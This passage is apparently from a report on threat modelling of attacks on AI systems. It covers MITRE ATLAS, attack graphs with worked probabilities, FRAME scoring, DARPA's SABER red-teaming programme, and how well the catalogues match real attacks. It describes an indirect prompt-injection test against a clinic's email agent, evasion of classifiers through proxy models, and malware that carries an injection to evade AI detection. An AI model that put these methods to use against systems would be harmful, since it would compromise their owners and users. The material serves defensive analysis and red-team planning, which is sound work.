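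Sometimes the attacker can ignore the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a video-processing AI application and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A malicious video file could make the server send requests to internal resources that outsiders couldn't reach. The team described this attack with three ATT&CK techniques and none from ATLAS. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

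However, breaking in isn't always the better route. Bitton and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical company that has a public prediction service, a vulnerable web server and a database of training data, and retrains its model every hour. An attacker who wants the model to make errors can either query it until they find an input that works, or break into the web server, use it to reach the database, and poison the training data.

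| Route | Likelihood of success | Impact | Risk (likelihood × impact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion through queries | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Web server, database, then poisoning | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Poisoning could do twice as much damage as evasion, but it requires three steps in a row to succeed. If the company maintained its servers so badly that both break-ins were certain to succeed, the risk of poisoning would rise to 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.23, higher than the risk of evasion. Which route is riskier therefore depends partly on software updates unrelated to machine learning.

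The likelihoods are fixed values assigned to ratings of low, medium and high, not measured frequencies. The printed formula for attacks on models assigns 0.35 to high performance and 0.71 to low, but the worked example does the reverse.

Breaking in makes the most sense when outsiders can't query a model, or when its answers reveal little. If anyone can query the model for a small fee, an attacker who only wants to fool it has less reason to break in.

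### Kill chains and attack graphs

If each stage of a linear kill chain depends on the one before it, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the stages' probabilities of success. This kind of chain suits an attack with one route.

A kill chain represents alternatives poorly. If the hospital's red team can either fool the classifier or switch it off, a single line has to leave out one option. Two lines would include both, but the phishing email would appear in each, and a reader might count it twice. A kill chain also has no natural way to show that an attacker failed, changed something and tried again.

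An attack graph connects actions with arrows. Some actions need every earlier condition to hold (AND), while others need only one of several (OR), so routes can split and meet again.

Attack Flow is MITRE's format and software for such diagrams. MITRE began developing it because defenders usually tracked one behaviour at a time while attackers used several in sequence, according to its *Attack Flow v3* (2022). A flow contains actions, conditions and operators such as AND and OR. MITRE Engenuity's *Adoption Spotlight* says the project also covers how attackers "handle uncertainty and recover from failure". For example, an analyst can draw a failed attempt, the condition that followed and the next attempt. *Vizualize, Understand, and Share with Attack Flow 3* (Haase, Carenzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that intelligence analysts, defenders and red teams all use Attack Flow.

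Version 4 of Attack Flow, released on 30 July 2026, supports ATLAS alongside ATT&CK, so a stolen password and a proxy model can appear in the same diagram under their catalogue names (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026). The software can also draft a flow from a written report and suggest techniques the analyst may have missed, based on which ones tend to occur together. Cunningham and Robbins mention only ATT&CK techniques among these suggestions, so the feature may be less useful for AI-specific steps.

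The analyst still has to check each suggestion, because it isn't evidence that something happened. The original report may also be weak. MITRE's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* advises analysts to set a confidence level after considering how the report's writers collected the data, what access they had, and how complete and how old the account is. For instance, a flow based on Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns would depend on logs that outsiders can't inspect.

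Attack Flow normally shows one attack. Bitton and colleagues used a logical attack graph, for which a program works out every attack route that a system's configuration allows.

| | Linear kill chain | Attack Flow | Logical attack graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | The usual stages of an attack | The steps of a particular attack | All routes the program's rules can find |
| Branches | No | Yes | Yes |
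| Repeated attempts | Not directly | Yes, as further actions after a failure | Only if someone adds them as alternatives or combines their probabilities |
| Main weakness | Leaves out alternatives | Depends on what the analyst knows | Misses any technique without a rule |

### A worked graph

Return to the hospital's red team, which wants to run its test program on a workstation. All the probabilities are invented.

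- **Shared step:** the team gets a staff member's login and reaches a workstation. This works with probability 0.8.
- **Path A:** the team collects verdicts on the workstation and trains a proxy model (0.9). It then tries up to three disguised versions of its program, each with a 0.4 chance of getting past the classifier.
- **Path B:** the team finds an administrator's password and switches the classifier off (0.25).

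All three disguised programs fail with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.784. Path A works with probability

0.9 × 0.784 = 0.706.

Both paths fail with probability (1 − 0.706) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.221. The chance that at least one works is 0.779, and the shared step has to work as well:

0.8 × 0.779 = 0.62.

Now suppose the hospital can halve one of these probabilities.

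| What the hospital halves | Red team's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 |
| The shared step, from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Training a proxy, from 0.9 to 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Each disguised program, from 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Path B, from 0.25 to 0.125 | 0.59 |

Halving the shared step's chance of success halves the whole campaign's chance, because the team can't get around that step. Improving the classifier so that each disguised program is half as likely to get past it cuts the campaign's chance by about a quarter, because the team has three tries and another path. The hospital may therefore reduce its risk more by protecting staff logins better than by improving the classifier, even though logins have nothing to do with machine learning.

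MITRE Engenuity's *Purple Teaming with Attack Flow* similarly recommends concentrating on techniques at the start of the flow and on chokepoints, the steps that many routes share, instead of defending against every technique. However, a defender can't do much about early steps that happen on the attacker's own computer, and halving one probability may cost far more than halving another. If better login protection cost ten times as much as a better classifier, the hospital might reasonably start with the classifier.

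The calculation assumes that each step's chance of success doesn't depend on how the others went, apart from the order shown. Real attacks break this assumption in several ways.

The three disguised programs come from the same proxy, so if the proxy is misleading, all three may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case where they all succeed or all fail, three tries are no better than one, and the total falls from 0.62 to 0.42.

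Attackers can learn from failure. If each failure helps the team improve the next program, raising the chances from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6, the total rises to 0.68.

**A failed attempt can alert the defender.** Suppose the team tries path B only after path A has failed, and by then the hospital has locked its administrator accounts. Path B can no longer succeed, and the total falls to 0.56.

**The team can also repeat the shared step.** With two independent attempts at a login, the total chance of success is 0.75. Halving the chance of success for each attempt lowers the total only to 0.50, a cut of one third. A chokepoint is therefore weaker than it looks on the diagram when operators can replace closed accounts, as in the distillation campaigns.

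A program can also combine the paths incorrectly. If it first calculates the probability of completing each path, 0.56 for A and 0.20 for B, and then treats the paths as independent, it gets 0.65 instead of 0.62. The paths aren't independent, because both fail if the team never gets a login. Bitton and colleagues' formula for alternatives multiplies probabilities as if they were independent, so it would overstate the risk in this example.

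Another choice is how much each step covers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which concerns attacks carried out with AI, decides separately for each step whether to model a whole tactic or its individual techniques. It keeps reconnaissance as one step because reconnaissance almost always succeeds. Dividing a step like that requires more estimates without changing the total much.

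### From a catalogue entry to a repeatable exercise

An ATLAS technique describes a method, but it doesn't tell the clinic what to do on Tuesday morning. An emulation plan adds the missing details so that a team can carry out the same steps again later. A plan for the clinic's email agent might include this entry:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
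| Requirement | A test mailbox that the agent can read |
| Procedure | Place a marked test message in the mailbox and ask the agent for a summary |
| Success | The agent tries to send a dummy invoice to the team's own address |
| Stop if | The agent opens a real patient's file |
| Record | The model version, its settings, the number of attempts and every action |

Software can run such plans automatically. Caldera, a free platform from MITRE, builds attacks on ordinary networks from modular steps called "abilities". According to ADMIN Magazine, a defender can run the same playbook repeatedly while adjusting the defences.

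Equivalent tools for attacks on AI were at an early stage in May 2026. Cunningham and Dotter reported that MITRE's Secure AI project had produced guidance and playbook structures, and had written its chatbot scenario for Ansible, a tool that sets up and controls computers from written instructions. They said the public code release and the Caldera plugins were planned.

Developers can also start from a defence. In *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, Wilson (2025) took an ATLAS mitigation, the use of guidelines to steer a generative model, and automatically tested it against prompt injection during development. These tests can catch a change that weakens the guidelines before customers use the product, but they can't cover access that the application gets only after a customer installs it.

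Because a language model's responses vary, the team has to repeat each test. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a rate measured in one session may not reproduce. They recommend repeated runs, with attempts that fit the application. A banking chatbot and a medical one may get different rates just because the testers asked them different things.

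Suppose an injection against the clinic's agent works in 3 of 20 attempts before a repair and 1 of 20 afterwards. The measured rate has fallen from 15 to 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 3 to 38 per cent and 0 to 25 per cent, so the repair may have done nothing. With 30 successes in 200 attempts before and 10 in 200 after, the intervals are about 10 to 21 per cent and 2 to 9 per cent, which is much better evidence of an improvement. Even if 50 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

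Microsoft's red team works in what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles, in which testers attack, developers make repairs, and testers attack again. The company used this approach on its Phi-3 language models. Since a repair can introduce a new weakness, the next round should include more than the attack that worked last time. The team doesn't expect to remove every weakness, so it aims to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

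A fixed playbook covers only attacks that have already been seen. Microsoft's PyRIT software helps by generating variations and scoring the results, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on people to decide which risks matter and to design attacks on whole systems. They also found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, or better, though this comes from one company's team, which didn't publish success rates for the two approaches.

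### Ranking attacks with FRAME

A red team can't prepare every technique in ATLAS. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a way to choose among them by giving each attack a score from 0 to 10 for its feasibility, success rate and impact.

The people who run a system answer a questionnaire about it and about one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. FRAME turns the answers into scores between 0 and 1 for each condition an attack needs, multiplies them, and rescales the result to get a feasibility score *F*. It takes the success rate *R* from a collection of published attacks, preferring those on similar systems. It makes separate estimates for digital attacks (*d*) and physical ones (*p*), such as a sticker on a road sign, and combines them:

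*L* = 1 − (1 − *F*_d*R*_d)(1 − *F*_p*R*_p).

The impact *I* combines the severity *v* of each kind of harm:

*I* = 1 − Π(1 − *v*).

The score is 10 × *L* × *I*. Take an attack with *F*_d = 0.8, *R*_d = 0.6, *F*_p = 0.3 and *R*_p = 0.2. Its likelihood *L* is 1 − 0.52 × 0.94 = 0.51. If it causes two harms with severities 0.7 and 0.4, then *I* = 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82, and the attack scores 4.2. (The impact formula in the paper omits the initial "1 −", apparently by mistake, since a worse attack would then score lower.)

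FRAME scores some attacks as zero because the attacker lacks something they require. For example, it rules out attacks that need confidence scores if the service returns only verdicts.

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems. One ranked product reviews for an online shop, and the attacker could post reviews while posing as a buyer. The last column shows the scores after adversarial training.

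| Attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion by posting variations and watching their rank | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Evasion prepared on a proxy model | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Slowing the system down, using measured delays | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system down, using a proxy model | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Copying the model | 2.682 | 2.682 |

The training reduced the two evasion scores by 70 per cent and left the others unchanged, so slowing the system down moved to the top of the list. The scores are given to three decimal places, which is more precise than the method justifies. A language model extracted the success rates from academic papers, and its average accuracy score was 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. The papers also report attacks under researchers' conditions, where nobody may be watching for suspicious queries. For this reason, experts who reviewed FRAME suggested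 adding a question about the number of queries.

Those experts rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10. But there were only three of them, and they saw its rankings before giving their opinions. The system owners who agreed with the rankings had also filled in the questionnaires. A stronger test would be to have experts rank the attacks without seeing FRAME's rankings, or to compare its rankings with what a red team managed to do.

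FRAME also scores each attack separately, whereas an attack graph shows how one attack helps with another. Copying the review model ranked last of the five attacks because the copy itself did the shop little harm. But an attacker could use the copy to test deceptive reviews offline, which is why Pearce and Severi would have started by copying the model.

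## Military planning of attacks on AI systems

A military red team may have to fool a vehicle crossing rough ground in poor light, through sensors the team has never handled, whereas the hospital's red team attacks a program on a stationary workstation. The main public example of such military work is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a two-year programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched in March 2025.

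DARPA wants to build a red team that can attack American military AI under realistic conditions, and develop a method that other military testers can copy. The targets are ground vehicles and drones that US forces could deploy within one to three years. DARPA has limited the programme to models that interpret sensor data, so it does not cover language models or prompt injection.

### Why laboratory results may not hold on a battlefield

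DARPA says on its programme page, *SABER*, that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". According to its request for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), researchers usually control a model's input exactly and often have its parameters, whereas an enemy would have to steal the parameters or do without them. Glare or bad weather could also weaken the effect of a printed pattern placed in a field. DARPA treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how well attacks work, and considers it an open question whether real attacks can reach it.

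Fraudsters had already beaten the Shanghai tax office's face recognition, and Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the Chinese company Tencent made a Tesla veer while driving. Both were attacks on products in everyday use. Nobody had publicly shown a similar attack on a military system in the field. A government that had managed one would probably keep quiet about it, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence about what armies can do.

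### Joining physical, cyber and electronic methods

DARPA groups the methods as PACE (physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare). Physical methods include printed patterns and decoys. Adversarial AI methods are used to calculate things such as which pattern will mislead a model. Cyber methods get into computers, and electronic warfare uses emissions to disrupt or mislead sensors and radio links. Bastian (2025), the army officer who manages SABER, told potential bidders that nobody had yet combined all four.

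His presentation marks eight points of attack on a system that turns sensor data into decisions. The last column gives the nearest term for each.

| Where | What the attacker does | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, while the system collects training data | Changes them so that the sensors record misleading examples | Poisoning |
| Sensors | Interferes with them directly | Poisoning or evasion, depending on how the system uses the data |
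| Link from the sensors to the data store | Corrupts data on the way | Mostly poisoning |
| Database | Gets in and alters the stored data | Poisoning |
| Model | Alters it directly | Poisoning |
| Data feed to the working model | Degrades it | Evasion, or an attack on availability |
| Working model | Probes it for information about the model or its training data | Extraction |
| Surroundings, while the system is in use | Adds a backdoor trigger, or a pattern that misleads the model | Backdoor or evasion |

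Only two of these, altering and probing the model, involve contact with it. Bastian complains in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work has been "overly focused on the model".

DARPA uses the term "AI kill chain" for a sequence of steps that uses one or more of these methods to degrade a system's output. For example, an attacker might break into a computer to copy a model's parameters, use them to calculate a pattern, print the pattern and leave it where a vehicle will pass. In another of DARPA's examples, an intruder poisons the data used for retraining so that the model performs badly in one kind of environment but does well on the test range. The army would accept the vehicle and discover the problem in the field.

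Combining attack methods matters most when a vehicle has several sensors. Suppose a pattern fools the camera on 50 per cent of passes and a second method fools the lidar, a laser distance sensor, on 40 per cent. If the vehicle makes a mistake only when both sensors fail, and the failures are independent, the attack works on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of passes. Lohn recommends redundant sensors as a defence, because a car that misreads a stop sign may still stop when its laser detects crossing traffic.

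SABER's rules let the red team use a cyberattack to change what the model perceives, and so make the vehicle steer badly, but not to take over the steering directly. They also exclude attacks on the other side's command centres. These limits keep the programme focused on weaknesses specific to AI, but they also mean that commanders can't use its results to judge whether fooling the model is a better way to stop a vehicle than jamming its radio or digging a ditch across the road. In attacks on companies, ordinary intrusion was often easier than attacking the model, and the same may be true in war.

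### From information about the system to revised TTPs

Bastian describes the red team's work as a cycle. The team gathers information about the target system, selects methods, tries them in the field, and uses the results to revise its TTPs and tell researchers what to develop next.

Suppose the team learns that a vehicle depends on its thermal camera after dark. The team selects a heated decoy, which works in a field test on a dry night but fails in rain. It then notes in its written procedure that the decoy only works in dry weather, and asks researchers for one that works when wet.

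The request for proposals doesn't guarantee the red team any passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters before an attack. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) on the programme, issued later the same month, adds that the agency will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. The last apparently means that the attacker can't query the model. DARPA will also vary how hard the attacks are to notice.

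A comparison of attacks made with different levels of access to a model could be one of SABER's most useful results. Lohn points out that someone who recovers a crashed spy drone has an exact copy of its model. If an attack slowed a vehicle by 40 per cent when the team had the model's parameters but by only 5 per cent when it didn't, the army would have good reason to make models erase themselves after a crash.

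DARPA wants to eventually have a software agent that takes information about a system and recommends attack methods likely to work against it, so that testers don't have to choose at random.

### The ground vehicle and the drone

The programme has two exercises, each nine months long.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
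| Task | Drive across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Camera, thermal camera, GPS, lidar, radar | Camera, perhaps a thermal camera |
| What the red team tries to do | Lower the average speed | Make more missions fail |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

Each exercise includes four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The team uses only existing methods in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds newly developed methods in the other three.

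Redundant sensors may not stop a red team that aims only to slow a vehicle down. The team plans to interfere with the software that locates the vehicle and detects its surroundings. The software then has to estimate how certain its results are and set a safe speed. If the camera data show a boulder and the lidar data show open ground, a vehicle programmed to be cautious will slow down or stop. This prevents a crash but lowers the average speed, so the red team achieves its aim by causing a false reading in only one sensor.

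An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers are adding AI that lets the drone finish its mission alone. Jamming then no longer stops the drone, but it still cuts off the pilot, who might have noticed that something was wrong with the picture. In the drone exercise, a red team could use electronic warfare to force the drone to rely on its model, then mislead the model.

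A person still supervises in DARPA's exercises, and the red team gets credit for degrading that person's decisions as well as the machine's. According to a bidder's question in DARPA's FAQ, the ground vehicle comes from RACER, another of the agency's programmes. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that in a test at Fort Knox in October 2026, four RACER vehicles moved and detected simulated enemies by themselves, but a human operator had to approve any shot. An attacker could hide a target from such vehicles without deceiving the operator, who would probably never hear about it, but would have to deceive both the vehicles and the operator to make them shoot at the wrong thing.

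### Schedule, contracts and results

DARPA planned to start in November 2025, but the contracts now on record began on 1 February 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to an award notice in SAM Daily (2026), and Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to BidPulsar. The contract database HigherGov lists 51 bids and gives 31 January 2028 as the end of BAE's contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

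The plan allows four months for preparation, so counting from February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. The baseline experiment would have been around the end of June 2026, and more experiments were due in August and November.

DARPA doesn't appear to have published results from any of them, so SABER has not yet provided public evidence for or against its premise. The work goes up to the Secret level, and DARPA must approve anything the contractors want to publish, so the public may never see the most important findings.

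### What the effectiveness score measures

DARPA scores the red team with the formula

*R* = 1/(*aP* + *bT* + *cC*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in that exercise. A higher *R* is better for the red team.

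Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 10 metres per second to 6, so *P* = 0.6. With *T* = 0.5, *C* = 0.4 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25,

*R* = 1/(0.3 + 0.125 + 0.1) = 1.90.

The next table compares this attack with three alternatives.

| | *P* | *T* | *C* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.90 |
| Same effect in less time | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.11 |
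| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Same effect, much faster and cheaper | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.67 |

Saving time raises the score by about 10 per cent, which is reasonable. But a team that stayed in bed would score 2.00, more than the team that slowed the vehicle by 40 per cent. Doing nothing always scores 1/*a*, and an attack beats it only if

*bT* + *cC* < *a*(1 − *P*).

For the original attack, the left side is 0.225 and the right side is 0.2.

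The metric therefore needs a minimum effect. For example, DARPA could decide in advance to count only attacks that reduce *P* to 0.8 or less. Bastian's presentation includes a graph of *P*, *T* and *C* with a "feasibility boundary" and a "feasible region", but doesn't define either. A feasibility boundary would usually mean the limit of what a team can achieve, since no team can cripple a vehicle instantly and at no cost. That limit wouldn't solve the problem, because doing nothing is always feasible. The boundary would solve it if DARPA means that an attack must have some minimum effect to count as feasible, but DARPA doesn't say so in the published documents.

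DARPA expects *R* to rise above the baseline by 10 per cent in the third month of each exercise, 20 per cent in the sixth and 40 per cent in the ninth. The attack in the last row of the table is much faster and cheaper, so it meets the final target even though the vehicle goes no slower than before. An army might well value the savings, but "40 per cent more effective" would give most people the wrong idea of what had improved. DARPA says it designed the metric to bring out a range of trade-offs, so it would help to publish *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

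The presentation also has two apparent mistakes. Bastian calls 1/*R* a proxy for operational security risk, but 1/*R* goes down as attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper, although the risk should go up. For the drone exercise, he appears to use the rate of failed missions as the numerator of *P*. If a drone normally completes 8 missions in 10 but fails 6 in 10 under attack, that gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the attack made every mission fail, *P* would rise to 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the red team would get a worse score for a better attack. The request for proposals correctly defines *P* as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, which gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

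Even the correct *P* may be unreliable after a week of testing. With only ten flights under each condition, chance alone would produce a drop at least as large as one from 8 successes to 4 about 8 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. DARPA may also change the weights between exercises, so a score for the drone won't be comparable with one for the ground vehicle.

### The dispute over offensive use

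DARPA presents SABER as protection for American forces. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says soldiers "deserve to know the AI they're using is secure". But the agency told bidders who asked about defence that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will give feedback to the people who build the vehicles and drones, but making those systems more robust is outside the programme. Ways of attacking an opponent's AI-equipped drones are "certainly within scope". DARPA expects the organisations that take over the results to include US Cyber Command, which also conducts offensive operations.

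Lohn argues that the benefits of attacking other countries' AI "often do not outweigh the costs". He thinks the United States is among the countries best placed to benefit from AI, so it has the most to lose if attacks on AI become normal. Restraint could help establish international norms, especially against attacking civilian systems and critical infrastructure. It might also help the government recruit AI researchers, some of whom are reluctant to work on weapons.

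He concedes that making an enemy weapon misidentify its targets has obvious military value, as does stealing an enemy's model, and that the threat of such attacks might discourage an opponent from fielding dangerous AI weapons at all. He also accepts that opponents will decide for themselves whether to show restraint. His conclusion rests on judgement, and it is more convincing in peacetime than in war, because an army that is already shooting at enemy drones has little reason to refrain from fooling them.

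The opposing argument is that fooling a machine is a new version of denial and deception. Armies have always tried to deny the enemy information, as with camouflage, and to deceive him, as with dummy tanks. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack*, an article on the law of war, holds that the basic intent behind adversarial inputs is "nothing new". If a commander may paint a truck to hide it from a pilot, he may presumably also paint it to hide it from a model. Bastian's presentation makes the same connection with a picture of a target, its camouflage and a decoy, all meant for an infrared recognition system.

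The comparison works well for hiding things but less well for poisoning a database or redirecting a weapon, which can affect people far from the battlefield.

### Uncertain effects and loss of surprise

A commander who covers a truck with a pattern meant to hide it from drones may not learn whether it works until a drone attacks, whereas one who shells a radar can usually find out whether he hit it. If the pattern hides the truck on 70 per cent of passes, the chance that no drone spots it in five independent passes is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The pattern might still be worth having if drones would otherwise spot the truck every time, but it would be a bad idea to plan on the truck staying hidden all day.

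Lohn explains that attackers generally need more information about a model to cause a specific mistake than to cause just any mistake. For example, an army might be able to make a drone overlook a truck but not be able to make it report a bus instead.

Using an attack can also reveal it to the enemy, who can photograph the pattern and then retrain his model on it or tell his operators to watch for it. A commander with one good pattern may therefore want to save it for an important battle, but the longer he waits, the more likely a routine update will make it useless. Testing it on enemy drones first would show whether it works but might also reveal it. This is a practical reason to test on one's own systems, as SABER does, although an enemy's model may behave differently.

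Lohn thinks that finding a new attack currently costs less than retraining a model. If he is right, it is less serious for the enemy to discover one pattern than a secret flaw in ordinary software, because the manufacturer can often patch the flaw for good, whereas discovering the pattern reveals only one procedure and the technique still works. But the army also has to print the new pattern and get it to every unit, while the enemy may be able to send an updated model over a network.

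### Escalation and harm to civilians

Attacks on AI can also make a weapon do something that neither side wanted. The Forge, an Australian defence website, warns that such attacks can lead to fratricide, in which forces fire on their own side. Suppose a misled drone hits a village across a border. Its operators may not know whether the cause was an attack, a software fault or bad weather. The neighbouring country will probably blame whoever launched the drone, so the side that misled it could accidentally start a second conflict.

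The Forge describes attacks on commanders' understanding of events as a more serious problem than attacks on individual weapons. Tampered data from several sources can affect decisions about supplies and strategy as well as targets. Australia's defence strategy relies on deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an attack would fail. An opponent who thinks he can blind the defender's AI may be more willing to attack. He might also be wrong, and start a war he would otherwise have avoided.

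The risk to civilians depends on the type of attack. Hiding a truck from a drone prevents a strike unless the drone finds another target. Making the drone mistake a bus for a truck directs a weapon at the passengers. Responsibility is hard to assign in the second case because one side launched the drone and the other caused the mistake. According to the article on the law of war, clearer rules would protect civilians and make both sides more accountable.

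Attacks meant for military systems can also harm civilians. Because attacks can transfer between models, a pattern left on a road for an army vehicle might also affect a civilian car. Poisoning a public dataset is riskier, because the attacker can't control who trains on it. These attacks are therefore easiest to justify when an army uses them to hide its own equipment, and hardest to justify when they change a weapon's target or spread through public data.

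### Doctrine on countering an opponent's AI

Military doctrine usually depends on experience, which armed forces don't yet have with attacks on AI. In March 2025, Bastian said that the US Department of Defense had no TTPs based on real operations for carrying out AI kill chains, and that it lacked suitable test grounds, adequate tools, and proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. But it did have a guidebook for ordinary cybersecurity, with six phases of testing that run from understanding the requirements to a full adversarial assessment.

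SABER should fill part of this gap. The government team will write up the TTPs that worked and pass them to military testers. The program is currently scheduled to finish around January 2028, and much of the result may be classified. The instructions will cover how to test American systems, but not when a commander may use the same methods on an enemy.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, used expert interviews, a workshop and scenario exercises to examine how opponents might counter military AI and what that would mean for NATO's doctrine and deterrence. Its study and the article on The Forge are analysis and don't bind commanders. Official doctrine would have to specify, among other things, who can authorise an attack that might redirect a weapon, and whether a field commander may use up a method that another unit is saving.

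## How well the catalogues match what attackers do

Armed forces have too little experience of attacks on AI to base doctrine on, and civilian defenders depend on the catalogues for their doctrine. A catalogue can mislead these defenders by including methods that attackers don't use or omitting methods that attackers do use.

### What the ratings and case studies add up to

MITRE rates 45 of the 101 techniques in the July 2026 ATLAS file as realized (a real attacker has used them), 51 as demonstrated and 5 as feasible. Many of the realized techniques have little to do with machine learning. More than half of the 32 techniques that apply only to ordinary company IT, such as logging in with stolen accounts, are realized, compared with about two in five of the other 69. Real attackers have used at most a third of the 12 that apply only to AI agents.

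Some of the 45 techniques are ways of attacking with AI, such as Generate Malicious Commands, which APT28 used in its malware. A realized technique is supposed to have been used against an AI-enabled system, but nothing in the record suggests that the systems of APT28's victims used AI.

There is less evidence for the more specific descriptions. No more than about a third of the 77 sub-techniques are rated as realized. MITRE gives prompt injection that rating, but only one of its three sub-techniques, direct injection, has it too. Indirect injection, which the stranger used against the clinic's email agent, is rated only as demonstrated. That rating may be out of date, because another record cites a report from the security company Check Point on malware containing a prompt injection meant to get past AI detection, and hiding text in a file for somebody else's model to read is indirect injection.

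Case studies show who produced the evidence. Here are twelve from ATLAS, covering several kinds of attack.

| Type | Cases |
|---|---|
| Incidents (4) | Shanghai tax fraud, ID.me fraud, ransomware samples sent to VirusTotal, LLM jacking |
| Work by researchers or red teams (8) | Cylance bypass, machine translation, Palo Alto Networks' test, Microsoft's Azure exercise, four OpenClaw cases |

The twelve aren't a random sample, so the ratio for the whole catalogue may not be two to one. The incidents were also technically simpler than most of the exercises. As far as the public accounts show, none of the four attackers had to calculate anything about a model. In two incidents, people fooled identity checks with animated photographs or a wig. In another, criminals resold stolen accounts. In the fourth, the VirusTotal case, nobody has shown that the files changed any classifier.

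### Why the proportions don't show how common attacks are

Researchers publish their attacks as part of their job, but criminals don't publish theirs. Victims may not notice an attack or may prefer to keep quiet about it, and nobody has to report one to MITRE.

Suppose researchers carry out 100 exercises in a year and publish 90 of them, while criminals carry out 400 attacks. If victims notice one attack in five and report a quarter of those, the catalogue receives 90 exercises and 20 attacks. A reader would think exercises were more than four times as common as attacks, when there were actually four attacks for every exercise. These numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones.

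The chance of detection also depends on the technique. A company whose AI account has been stolen will probably see the bill, but it may never learn that someone trained a proxy model on its AI's answers. MITRE notes that an attacker can test a finished input with very few queries, or on an offline copy, so the test is hard to detect. A rating of "demonstrated" can therefore mean that criminals don't use a technique or that they use it without anyone noticing. The same doubt applies to DARPA's statement that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings.

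### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much research on evasion assumes an attacker who uses gradients to work out how to change each feature of an input. Giovanni Apruzzese and five colleagues, from industry and universities, challenged this assumption in the 2023 conference paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's group could not identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real-world attack.

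How much that proves depends on how many real attacks investigators have traced in detail. Suppose one evasion attack in ten uses gradients. If investigators find out how the attacker made the input in only five cases, there is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five used gradients. With 50 cases, the chance of finding none falls to about half of one per cent.

More recent support comes from research on network intrusion detection, where a model looks for signs of an attack in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against these systems because outsiders can't see the model's gradients and operators don't design the systems for outsiders to query. The features of real traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust each one freely. The paper describes blind changes as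 more practical, since they require no queries or knowledge of the model.

These are good reasons to expect few gradient attacks on such systems, but they don't rule out attacks that use a proxy model trained on public traffic data. The paper's case for doing without the usual resource-intensive defences is also stronger if the attacks are rare, so its view of how rare they are may not be impartial. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* adds that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that keep changing, because an attack prepared against one version of a model may fail against the next.

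In *Adversaries sometimes compute gradients* (2024), the security blogger 5stars217 replies to the slogan by arguing that we should look at government-backed groups rather than criminals. These groups have university partners, machine-learning staff and large computers, and they want to leave as little as possible to chance. They can buy or steal a security product and study its model at leisure. The blogger also trained a phishing detector on public data and used it to find changes that made a test page look less suspicious to the model.

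This shows that a small red team can do such work, but not that spies do. The post makes most of its claims about government groups without support, and some of its evidence suggests otherwise. It describes criminals who broke into machine-learning systems and could have stolen models or poisoned data, but mostly used the computers to mine cryptocurrency. 5stars217 also concedes that attackers may not need anyone's gradients if they can steal the model, and that a model is only one part of most security products.

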